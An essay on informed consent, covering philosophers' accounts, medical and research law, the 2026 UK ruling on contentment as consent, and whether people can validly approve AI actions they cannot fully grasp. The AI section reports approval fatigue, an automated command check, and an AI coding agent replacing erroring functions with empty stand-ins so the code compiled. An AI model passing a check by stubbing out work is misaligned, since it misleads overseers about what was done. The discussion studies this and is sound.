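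The other argument is about how to design a disclosure policy. Ideally, researchers would tell each person what that person wants to know, but finding this out would take a lot of work. Many American jurisdictions instead require researchers to disclose whatever a reasonable person would want to know, which gives some people too much information and others too little. Sreenivasan thinks that consent forms mostly err by including too much. If people can decline parts of a long standard disclosure, they can each cut it down to roughly what they want without researchers having to work out their preferences in advance.

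This is a good practical argument for letting people skip information, provided they can tell what they are skipping. A heading such as "How we store your data" gives a fair idea of what follows, but one such as "Risks" could introduce a paragraph about bruising or about strokes.

### Choosing not to read

Dougherty defends a similar idea about people who tick a box to say that they have read a contract's terms and conditions when they have not. He thinks these people take responsibility for their ignorance if the terms are of reasonable length. Some research participants likewise decide that an information sheet is not worth the time to read.

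He turns this into the Voluntary Ignorance Principle, which holds that, for some facts, a consent-giver's ignorance does not invalidate his consent if the consent-seeker has fulfilled her duty to disclose the fact and he has chosen not to learn it. The consent-giver cannot complain that he agreed only because he didn't know, since he is responsible for not knowing.

Dougherty also applies this to the hazardous waste site. Suppose the officials put up a sign that starts with "Warning" and then lists the risks. The pedestrian reads only the first word and takes the shortcut anyway. He does not know the risks, but he cannot blame the officials for that.

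The example is persuasive because the pedestrian knows he is ignoring a danger. If he had mistaken the sign for an advertisement, he would have known just as little about the waste, but he would not have chosen to take an unknown risk. The same distinction applies to Billy, who stared out of the window while the doctor explained his brain implant. If he realized she was describing serious dangers and preferred not to hear about them, he is like the pedestrian who read the first word. If he assumed she had nothing important to say, he chose not to listen but did not knowingly accept any risk.

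Billy's doctor offers him the information, whereas Sreenivasan's dying patient asks her researcher not to give it. This difference probably matters little, because Dougherty also thinks that people can release someone from a duty to disclose, as he thinks Cameron does by agreeing to a surprise.

### What a person must know in order to decline

One reply to the dilemma is that a person can validly decline information only if she understands what she is giving up. Sreenivasan accepts this. He says that to decline the details of a trial's risks and benefits, someone may need to know that the trial has a specific balance of them, but she doesn't need to know what that balance is. If she did, she could never decline to hear it.

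His answer shows that people can make an informed choice to remain ignorant, but his example requires them to know very little. Every trial has some balance of risks and benefits. Suppose one trial might give participants a rash and another is likely to kill one in twenty of them. Someone who knew only that each had a specific balance of risks and benefits would not know that she was declining much more important information in the second.

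It seems reasonable to tell her at least that the second trial could kill her, and then let her decline the details. If she replies that she knows this and doesn't want to discuss it, she has shown she understands the most important thing. If she refuses even a hint, the researcher can't tell whether she has any idea what she is accepting. People may therefore still decline information, but someone who declines to hear about a grave danger needs a rough idea of how bad it could be.

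### Declining some facts but not others

Another reply is that people may decline only less important facts and must still understand the major risks. This avoids the contradiction because people can no longer decline any fact they must understand. But it abandons the standard view, because participants no longer have to understand everything that researchers must disclose.

The person who fears too much information could meet this narrower requirement, since she could skip the rules on data storage and still learn the major risks. The dying patient and the altruist remain a problem for it because they do not want to be told the risks.

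A variation on the refugee's case suggests that choosing ignorance can matter even for major risks. Suppose he and the medic share a language, and as she begins to explain, he says, "I know it's dangerous. Don't tell me how, just get me out." He does not know that he has a 50 percent chance of paralysis, but his consent to that risk seems much better than a thumbs-up from someone unaware of any danger. The medic should probably still tell him about the engineers, because he may not suspect there is a safer way out.

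The new refugee knows that there is a risk but not how large it is, and Dougherty thinks the original refugee could not take responsibility for being ignorant of either the risk's existence or its size. This case would be consistent with Dougherty's view if someone who accepts a danger however bad it turns out to be does not need to know how bad it is. The dying patient could then consent too, if she realized that the treatment could kill her. This reasoning would not cover an altruist who declined to hear the risks because he assumed they were minor.

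### An exception to the rule

Dougherty describes the waiver as an exception to the rule that valid consent must be informed. On this view, a person must either understand a fact or have chosen not to learn it. Sreenivasan is still right that understanding is not strictly necessary if a waiver can take its place. But the amended rule is just as demanding as the original for anyone who has not declined information. Helen neither understood the risk to her voice nor asked not to hear about it, so her consent would still be invalid under the amended rule. The dilemma therefore does not show that a fair opportunity to understand is enough.

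However, the exception needs an explanation, which is hard to give for anyone who thinks that valid consent requires substantial understanding. The dying patient does not gain that understanding by declining to hear the risks. Beauchamp and Childress could treat her like the woman who signs a form without reading it, but then they would have to accept that she cannot validly consent to the treatment she wants.

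The exception is easier to explain if the purpose of consent is to give people control over what others do to them, because someone who declines information also controls what she knows. But Helen also had some control over what she knew, since she could have asked questions. Someone who thinks her consent is invalid could answer that she did not use this control, because she did not realize she had missed anything.

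If the researcher may treat the dying patient because she agreed to it, her agreement has the same effect as valid consent, even though she does not understand the details of the risks. It therefore makes little difference whether one says that she gave valid consent or that she released the researcher from the duty to obtain it.

### People who try to understand and fail

The dilemma has little direct bearing on people who want the information but cannot understand it. They have not declined it, so a researcher who explains it again is not overriding their wishes.

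Beskow and Weinfurt report that about a third of the adults in the national biobank survey still fell short of adequate understanding on their second try, and that about half of the experts they interviewed would let them enrol anyway. Some experts opposed any required level of understanding because they thought respect for autonomy means letting people decide in their own way. One said that if people prefer to think about lunch during the explanation, that is not the researcher's problem. This is reasonable for people who ignore an explanation, but people who reread it and still get it wrong have not necessarily chosen to be ignorant.

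A rule that excuses ignorance only when it is chosen can also seem unfair. Suppose Ann and Ben join the same study without knowing its main risk. Ann knew that the form described serious risks but did not bother to read it. Ben read it three times and misunderstood it. Under this rule, Ann's consent could be valid and Ben's invalid, even though he took more care.

If Ben realizes that he has not understood, he can still agree to go ahead, and Dougherty's Assumed Risk Principle may then make his consent valid. If he wrongly thinks he has understood, he cannot accept the risk of being wrong, because he doesn't know he is taking it. This gives the rule some support, since Ann knew she was taking a chance, while Ben only tried to understand the risk, which is not the same as agreeing to run it.

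Researchers could also abuse the option to decline information. A researcher tired of explaining a study could invite everyone who fails a comprehension quiz to waive the rest of the explanation, and many might agree out of embarrassment. Offering everyone the choice before the quiz would make it easier to tell who really preferred not to know.

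## What courts and research codes require

Philosophers can leave open whether Ben's consent is valid when he reads a form three times and still misses the main risk, but researchers and judges need a rule. The main international research codes require researchers to make sure that people understand, while American and English judges have mostly asked whether the doctor gave a proper explanation.

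### Ensuring and facilitating

Under the Nuremberg Code, a research subject must have "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" to make "an understanding and enlightened decision". Millum and Bromwich, who quote the Code and its successors, read it as a statement of the standard view. But the Code's next sentence explains comprehension only by listing what researchers must tell the subject, such as the experiment's duration, purpose and hazards. The judges who wrote it seem to have assumed that people who are told these things will understand them.

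Later codes require researchers to check that participants understand. The Belmont Report makes researchers "responsible for ascertaining that the subject has comprehended the information", and adds that this obligation increases with the risks and may occasionally call for a comprehension test. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) publishes guidelines for health research worldwide. Under its Guideline 9, whoever obtains consent "must ensure that the potential participant has adequately understood the information provided". The guidelines list 26 items of information to provide. If 90 percent of people understood each item and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 6 percent would understand all 26, so how many people meet the requirement depends heavily on how strictly researchers interpret "adequately".

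The World Medical Association revised its Declaration of Helsinki in October 2024, instructing researchers to use plain language. It kept the rule from the 2013 version that researchers must seek consent only after ensuring that the potential participant has understood the information.

The Common Rule, which covers research that US federal agencies conduct or fund, is weaker. Since its last major revision, it has required consent to begin with a short presentation of key information, organized in a way that "facilitates comprehension". Researchers must also use language participants can understand and give them enough opportunity to discuss the study and think it over. They do not have to check that participants have understood, so a researcher who explained a trial as well as Helen's surgeon explained her operation would comply.

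The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drug trials regardless of who funds them, proposed a matching requirement in 2022. In March 2024, the FDA and the federal Office for Human Research Protections published draft guidance on key information. FDA guidance is not binding, and this draft addresses how to help people understand, not how to verify that they have. The results for the FDA-based form in Emanuel and colleagues' trial suggest that following official advice may not be enough to inform people.

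The codes could require researchers to ensure understanding because consent is invalid without it, or because researchers have a separate duty to help participants decide well, as Millum and Bromwich believe. Suppose a researcher follows the Declaration of Helsinki and asks a volunteer to describe the study in his own words, and he gives a convincing answer by rearranging phrases he doesn't understand. The researcher has probably done all that anyone could ask of her, but the Declaration doesn't specify whether his consent is valid. The Nuremberg Code comes closest to doing so, because it makes comprehension part of voluntary consent.

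### Negligence and battery

In 1959, the surgeon William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old clerk with back pain. Spence knew that about one percent of such operations lead to paralysis, but he did not mention the risk because he thought it might put patients off surgery they needed. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence told her it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed. Within hours he could not move his legs, and years later he still needed crutches.

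In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial and held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding. The court described true consent as the informed exercise of a choice, which requires "an opportunity to evaluate knowledgeably the options available". In a footnote, it added that a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to convey enough information has done his duty, "although the patient, without fault of the physician, may not fully grasp it". Helen would therefore lose if she sued her surgeon for negligence.

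This resembles the accounts on which validity depends mainly on how the consent-seeker behaves. But the judges were deciding when a doctor must pay damages for negligence, which is a different question from whether he had permission. They also repeated an earlier statement that uninformed consent does not authorize a surgeon to operate. If Canterbury had relied only on that point, he would have been suing for battery (unauthorized touching). His claim would have come too late, because patients had one year to sue for battery and three for negligence.

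A patient can also lose a negligence case even though his consent was invalid on most philosophical accounts. Suppose Spence had hidden the risk and Canterbury had made a full recovery. Bromwich and Millum would say that Spence controlled the decision, so the consent was invalid. The judges say that failing to disclose a risk, "however unpardonable", has no legal consequences unless the risk materializes. The patient must also show that a prudent person in his position would have refused if told. Dougherty asks instead whether this particular patient would have refused, so someone with an unusual but sincere objection could have a good moral complaint but no realistic chance of winning a lawsuit.

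In *Chatterton v Gerson* (1981), the English judge Mr Justice Bristow separated the two kinds of claim more sharply. Miss Chatterton had severe pain around an old surgical scar, and Dr Gerson injected a chemical near her spinal cord to block the nerves. After a second injection, her leg went numb. She argued that her consent was not real because he had not explained this risk. The judge held that a patient's consent is real once she has been informed "in broad terms of the nature of the procedure" and agrees to it. A complaint about undisclosed risks belongs in negligence, and Miss Chatterton lost on that claim too.

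The ruling comes close to Millum and Bromwich's minimum requirement, because a patient needs a basic idea of the act for her consent to count. It also roughly matches Dougherty's distinction between understanding an act and understanding its risks and alternatives. Ignorance of the act falls under battery, and ignorance of the risks and alternatives falls under negligence. The match is imperfect because Bristow referred to what the doctor had told the patient rather than what she understood. His phrase leaves it unclear whether consent is valid when a patient hears a plain request for a blood test and thinks it is a question about traffic.

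Judges may also have reasons for not treating a failure to disclose risks as battery that have little to do with whether the consent was valid. Battery puts a doctor in the same legal category as an attacker, and a patient can win without proving any injury. Someone could think that the consent of a patient who didn't know the risks was invalid and still find battery too harsh a charge against a doctor who meant well.

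### Reasonable steps to check

In *Al Hamwi v Johnston* (2005), an English court considered the case of a patient who had apparently misunderstood an explanation. Mrs Al Hamwi, who was pregnant and had a family history of a chromosomal disorder, had wanted a test for it but declined after counselling. She later gave birth to a severely disabled daughter. She said she had left the counselling believing that the test carried a 75 percent risk, when the real figure was about 1 percent.

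Mr Justice Simon rejected her claim. He held that clinicians should take reasonable and appropriate steps to satisfy themselves that a patient has understood, but need not guarantee that she has. This standard requires more of doctors than reciting the facts, though how much more depends on what counts as reasonable. It is close to Dougherty's view that a consent-seeker must respond to evidence of confusion. If a counsellor had asked Mrs Al Hamwi to repeat the risk in her own words, her answer would probably have revealed so large a mistake.

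She had refused the test, and her doctors had to respect her refusal however badly she had misunderstood. She could complain about the explanation, but not that they should have tested her anyway.

The UK Supreme Court held in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was small, which gave her a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. She was not told this by her obstetrician, who thought that most women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby did get stuck, and he has cerebral palsy as a result. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) explains that UK law had previously relied on doctors' professional judgement about what to disclose. Now doctors must discuss with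 patients which risks matter to them.

The justices said that the aim of this conversation is understanding, and that a doctor does not fulfil her duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information". They also accepted that a patient may decide not to hear about the risks, as Sreenivasan's dying patient does. But such a conversation may be hard to have in the time available. Allen and colleagues cite a survey of 550 UK surgeons in which 49 percent completed consent discussions in ten minutes or less.

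The last column of the table supposes that a person hears a clear explanation but misses a major risk.

| Rule | Closest philosophical position | If the person misses the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg Code | Autonomous authorization | Consent seems defective |
| Belmont Report, CIOMS, Declaration of Helsinki | Autonomous authorization, or a strict duty to help people decide | The researcher should find out and explain again |
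| US Common Rule | Fair opportunity to understand | The researcher has complied |
| *Canterbury* | Fair opportunity to understand | No negligence |
| *Chatterton* | Understanding of the act only | No battery |
| *Al Hamwi* and *Montgomery* | A duty to take reasonable steps, as in Dougherty | No negligence if the doctor took reasonable care, including checking |

### Why the law may ask for less than morality does

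Judges can have good reasons to adopt a disclosure rule even if morality requires understanding, so the court cases may not support philosophers who think that a fair explanation is enough. The main reason is that disclosure is easier to prove than understanding. Witnesses can testify about what a doctor said, and hospitals keep forms and notes. Canterbury's trial took place nine years after his operation, when nobody could have tested what he had understood on the day and his injuries might have coloured even an honest memory.

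The court in *Canterbury* similarly says that an injured patient's answer about whether he would have refused treatment is hardly more than a guess, and worries that relying on it would expose doctors to "the patient's hindsight and bitterness". It therefore asks what a prudent person would have decided.

Another reason is fairness to doctors, since a rule that held surgeons liable for every misunderstanding would punish some who had done everything right. The law can excuse those surgeons without treating the patient's consent as valid, just as the man who borrowed the wrong lawn machine did nothing wrong even though he lacked permission. Courts often decline to enforce real moral claims. If a lender waits too long to sue, for example, a judge may dismiss the case even though the borrower still owes the money.

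A patient's understanding is easier to prove if the hospital checks it before the operation than if a court has to establish it afterwards. The hospital could ask every patient to state the main risk and record the answer, which would be as easy to prove in court as a signed form. If the law doesn't require this, the reason must be something other than difficulty of proof, such as the time it would take or the patients who would be turned away because they couldn't answer.

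This may also explain much of the difference between the codes and the courts. A code guides researchers while they can still explain the study again, and an ethics committee can review their plans beforehand. A judge usually hears about a consent discussion only after somebody has been hurt, and has to decide who should pay. One could consistently believe that valid consent requires understanding, that researchers should therefore test for it, and that a surgeon who explained an operation clearly should not owe damages because her patient failed to understand part of it.

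### The ability to understand

Helen, Canterbury and Mrs Al Hamwi could all have understood a good explanation. English law deals separately with people who cannot. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks the capacity to make a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision.

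The Act requires everyone to presume that an adult has capacity. A person counts as able to understand if he can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures, and he need only retain the information for a short time. Helen therefore doesn't lack capacity just because she forgot the risk after two days, or because she failed to take it in when she was able to. Billy, who stared out of the window, also has capacity if he could have followed the doctor by paying attention.

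When someone lacks capacity, others must generally act in their best interests, much as Dougherty's medic must for the trapped refugee. The law does not treat the person as having consented. *Contentment is not consent*, by the legal scholar Craig Wells, quotes an official code on mental health treatment under which people without capacity cannot consent "even if they co-operate with the treatment or actively seek it".

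### Contentment and confinement

In 2026, the UK Supreme Court allowed an exception. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects people from being deprived of their liberty without legal safeguards, including speedy review by a court. Many people with dementia or learning disabilities live in homes they are not allowed to leave alone. In *Cheshire West* (2014), most of the justices held that a person is deprived of liberty if they are under continuous supervision and control and are not free to leave. Lawyers took the decision to mean that someone who lacks the capacity to decide where to live cannot consent to such an arrangement, however happy they are.

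Northern Ireland's health minister wanted a new code of practice under which people without capacity could consent by expressing positive feelings about their care. The Attorney General asked the Supreme Court whether the minister had the power to issue it, in a case known as the Reference. On 2 June 2026, seven justices unanimously held that the minister did, and overruled *Cheshire West*. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), a person without capacity may give "valid consent" to confinement if they are aware enough of their living arrangements to know and communicate whether they are happy with them. If there is serious doubt about how they feel, nobody should infer consent.

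The justices' best argument is that the old rule ignored the views of people who could express them. *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) quotes a passage that calls it "an arbitrary threshold" to disregard the views of everyone the rule covered because some of them cannot express any. A person may have a clear view of whether they are happy at home without being able to weigh up care plans. Official assessments can also intrude on people who are living contentedly. Wells, who opposes the ruling, accepts that the old rule created a real burden. Referrals in England rose from 13,700 in the year before *Cheshire West* to 332,455 in 2023–24, with a backlog of 123,790.

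The justices applied their test to MIG and MEG, two sisters from the 2014 case. MIG lived happily with a foster mother and never tried to leave, though her carers would have stopped her. MEG lived in a small residential home, where staff sometimes restrained her and gave her tranquillizers. The justices found that both had validly consented. They reserved their opinion on a third resident, P, whose restraint was more intrusive.

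Wells argues that treating contentment as consent confuses a feeling with an act. To consent is to use a power to change what others may do, and a contented person may not have used that power. He cites Dougherty's principle that consent is valid only if the person is in a good enough position to decide. A care home resident may be happy there without knowing that the door is locked. Wells also cites an earlier case in which a judge listed what a hospital patient would need to understand to consent to confinement, including that staff could restrain and search her and that the police might bring her back if she left.

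Wells does not need a principle as demanding as Dougherty's. A resident who smiles when he comes home from a trip may not meet even Millum and Bromwich's minimum, because he may not realize that anyone is asking for his consent. So even among critics of the standard view, it is hard to find a philosophical account of consent on which contentment alone would be enough.

The justices could reply that they were not using "consent" in this sense. In paragraphs reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, they distinguish valid consent to confinement from the consent needed to waive a Convention right. They treat the first as part of deciding whether Article 5 applies at all. They also say that a deprivation of liberty requires coercion. On this reading, a resident's happiness matters because it suggests that nobody is forcing him to stay.

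That claim is more plausible, but it can be made without the word "consent", and a person can be happy to stay without being free to leave. John Locke imagined a man who wakes in a locked room with a friend he has longed to see. He is glad to stay, but he could not leave if he wanted to. MIG was in a similar position.

The residents lose a regular independent check. Wells objects that the people who confine a resident also judge whether he is content, and that no independent person takes part in the review. By contrast, the law closely examines the consent of people who have capacity, so Wells thinks the ruling discriminates against disabled people. Staff can misread a resident's feelings. Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society, which intervened in the case, gave evidence about a man whose care provider regarded him as content while he was regularly breaking objects and hitting his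 head on hard surfaces. The safeguards gave his family a hearing, and they turned out to be right that he was unhappy. The charities called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*.

Wells would let contentment justify lighter and less frequent reviews without removing the right to them. This seems the better solution because it takes residents' feelings seriously and still gives someone outside the home a chance to notice a mistake. It would not remove the backlog, since somebody would still have to visit each resident. Belinda Schwehr (2026), in *AGNI: Overview and Critical Analysis*, takes a position between Wells and the justices. She agrees with the justices that consent under the Convention does not require legal capacity, but objects to any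 suggestion that someone else's will can replace that of a person who cannot express a view.

Judges are already finding the new test hard to apply. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) describes a later decision that a resident was "very likely" to be deprived of liberty, although his case appeared to have fewer of the relevant features than MEG's.

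## Authorizing AI actions that no human can fully grasp

MIG and MEG could not weigh up their living arrangements because of their disabilities. Competent adults can be in a similar position when an AI system proposes an action that nobody can fully understand. There may be too much to read, the material may be too difficult, or the consequences may be unknown.

### Too much, too difficult, or unknown

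Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026), who created Bun and now works for Anthropic, describes how he used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate it from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year. With up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, it took 11 days, and Sumner supervised the work alone. The change he approved added 1,009,272 lines. At one line per second, eight hours a day, he would have needed 35 days to read it.

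Sumner could probably have understood any page of the new code, because it closely followed code he already knew, but there was too much of it for him to understand it all.

Suppose Nadia is an engineer at a hospital. An AI system has written new control software for a radiotherapy machine, along with a 60-page mathematical proof that the software will never deliver more than the prescribed dose. She has plenty of time and reads every page. She understands what the proof is supposed to show, but she cannot follow the argument.

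In a different kind of case, toxic algae are spreading in Omar's lake, and an AI system has designed a microbe that eats them. The microbe works in laboratory tanks. The plan fits on one page and Omar understands every sentence, but nobody can predict what the microbe will do to the lake over ten years.

More time or more readers would help Sumner but not Nadia, who needs a better explanation or an expert she can trust. None of these would help Omar much, because the information he lacks doesn't exist yet. A real case can combine these problems. For example, Sumner also faced some uncertainty, since nobody had a list of the mistakes in the new code.

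*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) quotes the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who distinguishes algorithms with explicit rules too complex for people to understand from algorithms whose workings nobody, including the programmers, can identify. In both cases people don't understand how the algorithm works, but a doctor may still know how often it is right. Omar is in the opposite position, because he knows how the microbe is meant to work but not what its effects will be.

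Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the most pressing problem at the moment is the volume of AI output. They expect it to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand.

### Giving permission and checking for mistakes

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a computer's command line. When an agent asks to delete some of a user's files and she clicks "approve", she may be giving permission. Deleting the files without her permission would wrong her, but it is less clear who would have wronged her. Allen and colleagues point out that on many philosophical accounts an AI system cannot "take" consent, because it cannot bear moral responsibility. If so, her approval must give permission to whoever runs or deploys the agent.

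Approval can also be a way to catch mistakes. When an engineer approves a change to her employer's code, she is checking the work on behalf of the company and its customers, and she usually isn't giving up any right of her own.

These two purposes resemble those that Millum and Bromwich see in asking for consent, which are to get permission and to help people decide well. A careless click might give valid permission without providing a useful check.

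### How people approve AI actions now

Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, was built to ask before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these permission prompts.

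If 97 percent of commands were harmless, a perfectly careful person would approve 97 percent of them, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. An experiment that Anthropic describes in the same post gives better evidence. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

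Anthropic's automated check, "auto mode," blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding a human to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also explaining why it had decided to replace the prompts. But neither fact easily explains the drop over the course of a session.

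The testers could have understood these commands if they had read them carefully. Each prompt was short, but there were too many to read. People seem to pay more attention to plans, in which Claude sets out what it intends to do before starting. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, though some may do so because they prefer a different approach.

The same thing is happening to the review of finished code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) made between January 2024 and April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling the pull requests each engineer completed. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90 percent of the company's pull requests. Their number had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half.

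| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer also approved about twice as many pull requests per month without comment. Some may have read the code carefully, but it seems unlikely that most found the time.

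The share of changes that the company's engineers had to undo did not rise. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that this measure could miss defects that take longer to appear. They leave open how much a human must understand before code goes into use.

The understanding reviewers do have also increasingly depends on AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their own review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review at all. In the rest, people often steered the AI agent instead of checking its code independently.

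Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approving AI-written output without understanding it is "meaningless". They propose that AI companies let independent auditors choose pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If nobody on the team could explain a key part, work that depends on it would have to stop until somebody could.

Approval without understanding is "meaningless" as a way of catching mistakes, but it can still give permission. If a landlord signs a tenant's request to repaint the flat without reading the list of colours, the tenant may repaint. The audits also have limits. They don't require staff to explain why an AI model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. Someone could also pass by perfectly explaining a plan like Omar's, whose effects are unknown.

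### If the approver must understand the risks

The philosophers in the consent debate were not writing about AI agents, so any verdict on Sumner, Nadia or Omar is an inference from those philosophers' views.

On Dougherty's view, Sumner needed only a rough idea of how likely and how bad the mistakes would be, and of his alternatives. He did not have to read a million lines of code. He had good evidence about the mistakes. The new code passed all of Bun's existing tests, more than 57,000 on each kind of computer. Two other copies of Claude had reviewed each line, and Sumner checked that these reviews were catching real errors. He also read a lot of the code himself, side by side with the original. He knew the alternatives because he had already considered stricter coding rules and continuing to fix bugs one at a time.

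His team later found and fixed 19 things that the new version had broken. Sumner did not need to foresee these specific problems to have a fair idea of the risk. He also reduced the risk by not publishing a finished release when he approved the change, which gave the team time to find mistakes.

He might not have learned much more by reading everything. One of the 19 mistakes came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. In the finished program, Zig runs the code inside a certain kind of check, while Rust leaves that code out. A reader comparing the two versions could easily have missed the difference.

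The testers who approved a dangerous command were in a worse position than Sumner, though they had far less to read. Like Helen, they could not accept a risk they had not noticed. If valid consent requires understanding the risks, a real user's approval in the same circumstances would be invalid.

Nadia can perhaps accept the risk of not following the proof, as Dougherty's Assumed Risk Principle allows, but only if she knows how large that risk is. Suppose one in 200 of the system's proofs contains an error, and one error in ten would let the machine deliver an overdose. The chance of a dangerous flaw is then 1 in 2,000, which she can weigh against the benefits without understanding any of the proof. If nobody has checked enough of these proofs to estimate the error rate, she doesn't know how likely an overdose is, and her position is closer to Omar's.

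Omar's approval is not valid consent on a strict reading of Dougherty, because he does not know how likely or how bad the outcomes are. On the more lenient version, which allows volunteers to join the first human trial of a drug, he could consent if he realized that nobody knows how dangerous the microbe is. Hearing that it worked in tanks and assuming the lake would be the same would not be enough.

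AI makes the lenient version harder to apply. That version requires volunteers to have a rough idea of the dangers known to medicine, but an AI system may contain information about a danger that no human has yet extracted. If the developer could have discovered the danger by testing or questioning the system, it does not seem unknown in a sense that excuses anyone, because the developer would be like the researcher who had not read the leading journals.

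When approval fails, someone must either refuse the action or justify it without consent. Dougherty's medic could act in the refugee's best interests because she knew the odds. An AI system that cuts off an attack on a hospital's computers at three in the morning might have a similar justification, as long as people know roughly what that will do. Nobody knows whether releasing the microbe is in Omar's interests, so only a desperate algae problem would justify releasing the microbe without his valid consent. It would usually be better to test the microbe in a sealed pond and ask him again once there are results.

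### What patients need to know about opaque AI

Doctors already ask patients to accept advice from systems that neither doctor nor patient can explain. In Cohen's example, a physician recommends removing a patient's prostate and carefully explains the operation and its risks, but does not mention that an AI system recommended it after analysing his age, tumour size and medical record. On Cohen's reading of American law, a doctor is generally not liable for leaving this out. The law might require disclosure if the patient asks, if the system is especially opaque, if it plays an unusually large role in the decision, or if the hospital uses it to save money.

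The patient in this example understands the operation and its risks. The AI system matters because it affects how much he should trust the recommendation. He is therefore better placed than Nadia would be if she knew nothing about how reliable the proof was.

Some writers think patients must also be able to learn how the system reached its answer. *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings* holds that explainability is essential to any medical procedure because such procedures involve informed consent. According to *A dialectical lens for AI and medical humanities*, opaque systems turn informed consent into a formality because patients cannot understand the logic behind their treatment plans.

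*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments for and against requiring clinical AI to be explainable. One opponent says that informed consent has "never required a mechanistic understanding" of a treatment, only of its risks and benefits. Some supporters argue that a patient who learns how a doctor reached an upsetting diagnosis keeps some dignity and may find the diagnosis easier to accept.

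Patients do not seem to need to understand how an AI system works to give valid consent to the treatment it recommends. Few patients could explain how an anaesthetic works, yet their consent to surgery is generally considered valid. But an explanation can help a patient judge the risk. If the system recommended surgery because someone had entered the wrong tumour size, an explanation might reveal the error. Without one, the patient depends on the system's general record, which can be good enough for a limited task. Cohen describes a device that American regulators approved in 2018 to screen for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the result. The regulators relied on a trial with 900 participants.

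More recent work mostly addresses when and how doctors should mention AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends telling patients when AI meaningfully influences their diagnosis or treatment, but not asking them to sign a form for every background algorithm. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, suggest building on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient decide together. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, want bioethicists to separate questions about patients' autonomy from questions about their welfare and about justice. That separation helps here because telling a patient that a tool is unreliable does not make using it a good idea.

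European law mostly regulates what information people receive and does not test whether they understand it. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the results. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, though Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act is vague about how well. Neither duty applies yet, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that lawmakers have moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 61 requires that people who take part in real-world tests of these systems receive clear and understandable information before giving informed consent. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer a contract because of an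 automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used the customer's data, and that a complex formula was not enough. The court said it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result.

### If a grasp of the act is enough

On Millum and Bromwich's account, Nadia and Omar need to understand less to give valid consent. Nadia knows that she is permitting the hospital to install new control software, and Omar knows that he is permitting someone to put a microbe in his lake. Nadia need not follow the proof, and Omar need not know what will happen in ten years, as long as whoever asks for their consent makes the required disclosures.

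It is harder to say what Sumner permitted, because he had not read most of the change he approved. A short description such as "translate Bun into Rust without changing what it does" covers the whole change and sets a fairly clear boundary, but it leaves gaps. At one stage, Sumner wanted every part of the new program to compile, meaning the computer could turn it into runnable form without errors. Claude replaced the functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which met the wording of the request but not what Sumner meant by it.

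On Millum and Bromwich's account, a permission covers only what both sides took the request to cover, so Sumner had not permitted the stand-ins. That account is hard to apply to an AI system, because it is unclear whether a system takes a request to mean anything. One solution is to say that the permission covers what the approver meant, to the extent that a reasonable person running the system would have realized it.

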